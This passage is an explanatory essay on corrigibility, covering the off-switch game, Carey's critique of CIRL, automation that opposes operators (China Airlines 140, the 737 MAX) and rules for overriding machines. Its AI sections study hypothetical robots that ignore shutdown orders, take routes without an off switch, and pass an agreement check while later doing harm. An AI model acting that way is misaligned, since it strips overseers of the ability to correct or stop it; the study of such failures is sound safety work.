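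Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to check whether its model has the right features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and calculates how often it would have followed a person's first order if it had relied on its model. If the features are right, a robot using a suitable estimation method should nearly always follow that order. If it would often have disobeyed, the robot concludes that its model is probably wrong and obeys from then on. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one without the check.

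### When the goal model is wrong

The off-switch game is part of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what that reward is. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that CIRL fails in the situations where people need an off switch.

In Carey's main example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 to a person and a risky option worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct, but the robot does not. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the robot scores the bad outcome as +54 instead of −50. The robot gives no probability to such an error. With the faulty program, it expects the risky option to be worth 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that option whatever the person orders. It also ignores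 a later order to shut down.

The disaster happens in 5 percent of games and loses her 50 each time, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No game can be worth more than 2, so she loses on average however she plays. If the robot has a hard-coded rule to shut down on command, she can order the safe option first and shutdown second. A sound robot then earns her 1, while a faulty one goes for the risky option but shuts down before the disaster. Her average over all games is 0.9.

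The robot in this example is uncertain about the wrong thing. It assigns zero probability to a sign having been reversed, and as in the Bayesian example, no amount of evidence can change that.

Hard-coding is not a complete solution either. Carey shows that a faulty robot will take a route without an off switch if that route leads to its goal. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a robot with no incentive to remove or avoid it. Carey considers the theorems about uncertain robots "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

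Carey also constructs a case in which Milli and colleagues' check fails. Suppose a robot's program records two different actions, one good and one bad, under the same name. While the person orders the good action, the robot passes the check because it predicts her orders perfectly. When it later acts on its own, it performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot could ignore every order to shut down while its records show perfect agreement with her.

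### Partial deference

One reply to these objections is that imperfect deference can still prevent most harm. Suppose a robot works for a person for 100 rounds and has two actions, A, worth −1 to her, and B, worth 1. It proposes A, and she orders it to shut down. A robot that maximises her total value may stay on, because it can propose B in the next round. It then disobeys the order but still doesn't carry out A. If she can also tell it to wait, she can reserve the shutdown order for cases in which none of its actions would help, and it then has no reason to stay on.

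Asking also takes the person's time and attention. In the earlier table, waiting for a faultless person gains 1 when the probability of harm is 5 percent. If the interruption reduces the benefit to her by 1.5, the robot should act without asking. At 20 percent, waiting gains 4, so the robot should still ask. Few people would want a household robot that asked permission for every arm movement, so some actions without approval seem acceptable, provided that the robot's estimated probability of being wrong matches how often it is wrong.

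The same reasoning applies to a push. Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 if the robot's goal is right and −20 if it is wrong, and stopping is worth 0. Combining these values with the Bayesian example gives:

| Pushes so far | Probability that the goal is wrong | Value of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7.0 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 64% | −9.2 |

After two pushes, the robot does better by stopping than by continuing, even if it cannot tell what the person wants instead. If mistakes did more harm, one push would be enough reason to stop. Stopping requires much less understanding of the person than finding the right new goal does.

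The reply works for robots whose uncertainty about the goal is roughly accurate, even if the person makes mistakes or asking takes a lot of time or effort. It doesn't address Carey's sign-error case, because a robot that has ruled out the true goal will confidently carry on and interpret further pushes as more mistakes by the person.

### The model of a person that this requires

To learn from a push, a robot needs some model of a person who has aims. Losey and colleagues' robot uses a very small one, consisting of a few features, a weight for each, and the assumption that people's pushes tend to improve the result as judged by their own weights. Without that assumption, the robot could learn nothing about the weights from a push.

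This approach therefore conflicts with Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal for AI without human models, though the extent of the conflict depends on what the robot does with its model. Losey and colleagues' robot learns from each push but plans its next path as if nobody will push it again. They chose this partly to save computing time and partly because a robot shouldn't rely on people to move it. It also means the robot never plans to provoke a push, prevent one or influence the person who might give it.

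The robot in the off-switch game predicts what the person will decide, and it defers to her only if it needs her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot has another source of information about her preferences, it may do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable (2026)* lists the absence of such a source as a condition for deference, alongside accurate uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person. A robot that could learn a person's wishes by reading her messages would have less reason to leave the switch enabled.

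## Accidents and rules for automation that opposes its operator

Unlike Losey and colleagues' robot arm, which treats a push as evidence about what a person wants, an airliner's autopilot does not infer the pilot's wishes from a push on the controls. On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140 pushed against the autopilot for half a minute while trying to land at Nagoya in Japan. The aircraft, an Airbus A300-600R, later climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's official account, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), found no malfunction that contributed to the accident.

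### A hundred seconds at Nagoya

The elevators and stabilizer on an airliner's tail raise and lower its nose. Pilots move the elevators by pushing or pulling the control wheel. The elevators are hinged to the stabilizer, a larger surface that moves slowly and takes over steady loads so pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling. Pilots call this trimming. The stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving the stabilizer one degree has much more effect than moving the elevators one degree.

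The first officer was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sits just below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as a hand reducing thrust. This selected go-around mode, in which the automation abandons the landing and climbs away. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off. The captain noticed and told him to disengage go-around mode. Thirteen seconds after the mistake, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots, probably hoping they would help bring the aircraft back down to the approach path. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots engaged in it.

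| Local time | Event | Stabilizer, nose-up | Elevators, nose-down | Pitch of the aircraft | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | First officer triggers the go lever | 5.3° | 0.3° | 4.0° | 141 knots |
| 20:14:18 | Autopilots on | 5.3° | 3.5° | 5.3° | 145 knots |
| 20:14:25 | First officer keeps pushing | 6.7° | 5.6° | 4.6° | 146 knots |
| 20:14:37 | Stabilizer near its nose-up limit | 12.3° | 8.5° | 3.5° | 138 knots |
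| 20:14:49 | First officer switches the autopilots off | 12.3° | 9.9° | 5.5° | 129 knots |
| 20:14:57 | Stall protection adds thrust | 12.3° | 9.9° | 8.6° | 127 knots |
| 20:15:03 | Captain takes over | 12.3° | 14.1° | 10.6° | 128 knots |
| 20:15:11 | Captain decides to go around | 12.3° | 14.1° | 21.5° | 135 knots |
| 20:15:25 | Stall warning | 8.1° | 11.7° | 52.2° | 87 knots |

The pushing seemed to work for a while. The first officer also reduced thrust, and from about 20:14:26 the aircraft descended towards the approach path. But the stabilizer was moving in the opposite direction to the elevators, and its effect soon exceeded theirs. Two seconds after switching the autopilots off, the first officer told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

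The stall protection then increased thrust automatically, as it does when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The engines of an A300 hang below its wings, so the extra thrust raised the nose. The captain pushed the control wheel as far forward as it would go, but the aircraft still climbed. When he abandoned the landing and applied full thrust, the nose rose further. The aircraft stalled at about 1,700 feet and hit the ground at 20:15:45, a hundred seconds after the first officer had touched the lever.

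### Why pushing did not work

In most modes, a force of about 15 kg (roughly 150 N) on the control wheel disconnected this autopilot, but Airbus had excluded land and go-around modes from that function. In those two modes, a nose-down force of about 20 kg made a torque limiter slip between the autopilot's actuator and the elevators. The pilot could then move the elevators, but the autopilot stayed on and resumed control of them as soon as he let go. The first officer moved them, so he must have been pushing with around 200 N, ten times the push on the cart.

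The torque limiter did not affect the stabilizer. The autopilot continued to trim it for a climb, and the longer the pilot held the aircraft down, the further the stabilizer moved. The pilot and autopilot were two controllers with different targets, and the stabilizer acted like the cart's integral term. Switching off the cart's controller removes its accumulated force, but at Nagoya the accumulated correction was the stabilizer's physical position, which did not change when the autopilots disengaged.

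The push also could not change the autopilot's target, because the control wheel was not an input to it. The target depended on the selected mode. The pilots tried several other ways of changing what the aircraft was doing:

| Action | Entry point | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the land-mode button (probable) | Reference | None, because selecting land mode does not cancel go-around mode |
| Pushing the control wheel | Actuator or body | Elevators moved down, stabilizer moved against them |
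| Pressing the electric trim switch, apparently three times | Actuator or body | None, because an engaged autopilot disabled the switch |
| Switching off the autopilots | Power supply, in effect | Automatic trimming stopped, stabilizer stayed near its limit |

A pilot had to select both another vertical mode and another lateral mode to leave go-around mode completely. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the flight manual did not explain this properly. Turning the trim wheel by hand would have worked better than any of the four actions. French investigators pointed out, in comments printed with the Japanese report, that this disconnects the automatic trim and the autopilot while also bringing the stabilizer back.

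The same push on the control wheel had different effects in different autopilot modes. While the autopilot was capturing the approach path, pilots could push on the wheel to assist it, and it resumed control when they let go. In most other conditions, a firm push switched it off. In go-around mode, the push made the autopilot trim in the opposite direction. The commission thought the captain might have believed he could safely overpower the autopilot, either because pilots could assist it during path capture or because of his years on Boeing 747s. Alternatively, he may not have known that the autopilots were on.

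Little in the cockpit would have alerted him to his mistake. Two indicators and a pair of turning wheels showed the stabilizer's movement, but they were on the central pedestal, outside the pilots' forward view, and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had designed a sound, the "whooler", to signal stabilizer movement in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce it during automatic landings, and Airbus silenced it whenever the autopilot was in command.

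### Earlier incidents and a repair that could wait

Pilots had met the same problem before. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a review by the US aviation regulator, describes three incidents:

- In March 1985, an A300 crew tried to continue a descent after the autopilot had switched to holding its altitude. The stabilizer moved to its nose-up limit against their push, and the nose later rose to 24 degrees.
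- In January 1989, a captain approaching Helsinki triggered the go levers by mistake and pushed forward, as the first officer at Nagoya would do. He disengaged the autopilot when the stabilizer had reached eight degrees. The nose still rose above 35 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before he recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand.
- In February 1991, controllers at Moscow told the crew of an A310 to go around. The crew selected go-around mode deliberately, then pushed to make the climb less steep. When the autopilot changed mode in the climb, their push disconnected it, with the stabilizer far out of position. The aircraft pitched up to about 88 degrees, and stalled and dived repeatedly before they regained control.

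The conflict at Moscow was just as dangerous, even though the pilots' inputs and the autopilot's commands served the same goal and differed only in how steeply to climb. The incident also shows that an autopilot has to disconnect early, because once the stabilizer has moved far enough, disconnecting leaves the pilot with an aircraft that is already badly out of balance.

Airbus had added the 15 kg disconnection after the 1985 incident, with the exceptions for land and go-around modes. On 24 June 1993 it offered a further modification, classed as "recommended", that made the same force disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines received the notice on 29 July and decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair. None went for repair in the nine months before the accident. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the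 modification would have prevented the dangerous trim. Flight International reported that Taiwan's aviation regulator accused Airbus of failing to notify its customers, but the Japanese record shows that China Airlines did receive the notice. The commission instead criticised Airbus for not explaining the earlier incidents well enough for airlines to see that the change was urgent.

The NTSB (1994), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, made three recommendations to the FAA four months after the crash. Pilots should learn about the danger of opposing the autopilot in these modes. The autopilot should disconnect at any altitude and in any mode when a pilot applies a specified input. Pilots should receive a noticeable alert whenever the stabilizer moves, whatever is moving it. France ordered the modification within 24 months, and the FAA within 60 days.

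Airbus and the NTSB still disagreed about the 400-foot limit. Airbus reasoned that pilots close to the ground make only small inputs to refine an approach, and that forces should not build up much before landing. The NTSB worried that the stabilizer would still have time to reach its limit. Both positions have some merit, since an autopilot that disconnects when nudged just above the runway is also dangerous.

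French investigators objected to other parts of the Japanese report. They argued that the heavy force on the wheel was a clear warning, that every pilot learns to disconnect automation that behaves unexpectedly, and that the first officer had practised this situation in a simulator in 1992. The Japanese commission confirmed that an instructor had ticked off the exercise but could not establish how the first officer had carried it out. It also faulted the crew, because the captain took over late and neither pilot clearly reported what he was doing or feeling. But the French also supported automatic disconnection and had recommended it to their own regulator in June 1994. A design is poor if it is safe only when a frightened crew remembers one exercise from two years earlier, even if the crew should have remembered it.

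### Mechanism and frequency

The mechanism at Nagoya is well established. The flight recorder stored the position of both surfaces throughout. When investigators fed the recorded speed, attitude and other data into a simulation of the trim system, the simulation closely reproduced the recorded stabilizer movement. This is strong evidence that the computers worked as designed.

The recordings do not show who engaged the autopilots. When the captain said "disengage it", the Japanese investigators thought he most likely meant go-around mode, but the French thought he could equally have meant the automatic throttle.

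The reports also do not establish how common such conflicts were. Investigators knew of Nagoya and the three incidents, and the NTSB had an unconfirmed report of another near Atlanta in 1987. Nobody counted the flights on which a pilot pushed, felt unusual resistance and pressed the disconnect button, so the four or five known cases could mean that one such conflict in ten ended badly, or one in ten thousand. These cases justify a repair because each shows that the design permits the failure, but an engineer cannot use them to estimate a rate for other aircraft, let alone for robots.

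### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

In its letter about Nagoya, the NTSB noted that Boeing and Douglas autopilots could disconnect in several ways. It also mentioned switches that interrupt the electric trim when a pilot moves the control column against it. The Boeing 737 had such switches, but software on the 737 MAX, a newer version, could trim the stabilizer nose-down even while the pilots pulled back.

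This software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was meant to make the controls feel as they did on earlier 737s. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at a steep angle. A pilot in that situation would normally be pulling back on the column, so the designers had to let MCAS bypass the column switches.

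Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, the left-hand angle sensor gave a false reading, about 21 degrees too high in the Indonesian case. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and the cycle went as follows:

1. The false reading indicated a steep angle, so MCAS trimmed nose-down, by up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer.
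2. The pilots pressed their electric trim switches, which stopped MCAS and moved the stabilizer back.
3. Five seconds after they released the switches, the sensor still indicated a steep angle, and MCAS trimmed nose-down again.

The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times. The Ethiopian pilots cut the electrical power to the trim, as Boeing's procedure required, but at their high speed, air loads made the hand wheel very hard to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS activated again.

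To the pilots, the MCAS accidents must have felt much like Nagoya, with the stabilizer repeatedly moving against them, but the cause was different. At Nagoya the sensors were correct, and the stabilizer moved so far because the first officer's push on the column kept the aircraft away from the autopilot's target. MCAS did not respond to the pilots' force on the column. It activated on both flights because of an incorrect sensor reading, and it would have trimmed nose-down the first time even if nobody had been touching the controls.

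The pilots influenced the repetition because the software treated a press of the trim switches as the end of one episode, after which it could begin another. This reset rule was badly chosen. Unlike the cart's integral term, the software did not build up resistance in proportion to how hard or how long the pilots had opposed it.

The redesign, which the FAA made compulsory in November 2020, reflects this difference. To deal with sensor faults, MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than a few degrees. To prevent repeated commands, it activates only once each time the angle becomes steep. The redesign also limits the software's authority. MCAS can never move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column, so they can still prevail even if the other two changes fail.

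### When the pilot is the one who is wrong

Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft is a good argument against always making automation give way to the pilot, despite these accidents. The acceleration from turning too hard can drain blood from the pilot's brain, and a pilot who loses consciousness gives no input. Pilots who lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target until it is too late to climb, may give input that is deliberate but still fatal.

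The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic system for avoiding crashes into the ground in 2014. The software continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When an immediate recovery is the only way to miss the ground, it takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

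In May 2016, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn during training over Arizona. His F-16 rolled over and dived while his instructor, in another aircraft, called on him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. This count assumes that each aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is hard to doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

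Its designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until the last moment to act, and the pilot can cancel a recovery with a switch on the stick. Almost every pilot also wants the outcome it is designed to produce, whereas the go-around mode at Nagoya kept commanding a climb that the crew had never wanted. The stall protection at Nagoya is a closer comparison because it was also meant to save the aircraft, but its designers had not allowed for a stabilizer stuck near its limit.

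### Rules for overriding and stopping machines

Regulators specify which input must prevail, how much force that input may require and what the machine may do afterwards, because they can't write a rule for when the operator is right. In aviation and road vehicles, "overriding" a machine can mean overpowering it by force or replacing its commands.

| Rule | Entry point | Threshold | After release |
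|---|---|---|---|
| US autopilot rule, 14 CFR 25.1329 | Force on the flight controls, or a disconnect button | No number in the rule; guidance mentions 25 pounds (about 110 N) | An autopilot that has disconnected stays off until a pilot engages it |
| UN Regulation No. 79 on steering | Force on the steering wheel | No more than 50 N | The assistance may resume |
| EU emergency-stop requirements | A stop device, usually a button | Any operation of the device | The machine stays stopped until someone resets and restarts it |

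The FAA names Nagoya among the events that led it to re-examine its autopilot policy, and it later rewrote the rule. Under the current rule, the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. Each control wheel must have a disconnect button, and a visible and audible warning must signal that the autopilot has disengaged. In normal conditions, disengagement must cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. This last requirement addresses what happened after 20:14:49, when the autopilots disengaged and left the crew with a stabilizer near its limit.

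Under guidance published with the rule, the autopilot should disconnect when the pilot applies a "significant" force, meaning one consistent with an intention to overpower it, but not when a pilot bumps the column while climbing into the seat. On some aircraft, 25 pounds has proved suitable outside the approach, with higher forces acceptable during approach, landing and go-around. A single threshold is the simplest way to detect intention from force, and it works tolerably well because few things other than a pilot push on a control column.

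The same rule covers automatic throttles, and an accident in Tahiti shows why release matters. In September 1993, according to the FAA, the automation of an Air France Boeing 747 began a go-around that the pilot did not want. He held the thrust levers back by hand and continued the landing, but this did not change the automatic throttle's target. On touchdown one lever slipped from his grip and moved to full forward thrust while other engines were in reverse. The aircraft veered off the runway and came to rest in a lagoon, with four minor injuries.

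UN Regulation No. 79 covers functions that help a car stay in its lane or change lanes, and limits the force a driver needs to override them to 50 N, about the weight of five litres of water. It does not generally require a function to switch off after the driver overrides it. For lane changes, it allows the function to remain active as long as the driver has priority while overriding. A driver who moves left to give a cyclist more room may therefore have to keep holding the wheel against a gentle pull back towards the middle of the lane.

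An emergency stop prevents a machine from resuming on its own. The EU's Machinery Directive, which a new regulation is due to replace in January 2027, requires most machines to have a stop device that people can see and reach quickly. The device must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. The stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not start the machine itself. Hand-held machines are exempt, as are machines for which a stop device would not reduce the risk.

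An emergency stop button halts the machine whether or not the person meant to press it, so no classifier has to judge intent. If someone leans on it by accident, the factory loses a few minutes of production, which is acceptable wherever standing still is safe. An airliner in flight cannot stand still, so its rules concern handing control to the pilot while the aircraft is still flyable. A walking humanoid robot can stop safely, but cutting its power immediately may make it collapse onto the person who pressed the button. Its designers need a controlled stop, in which the robot sits or kneels before losing power.
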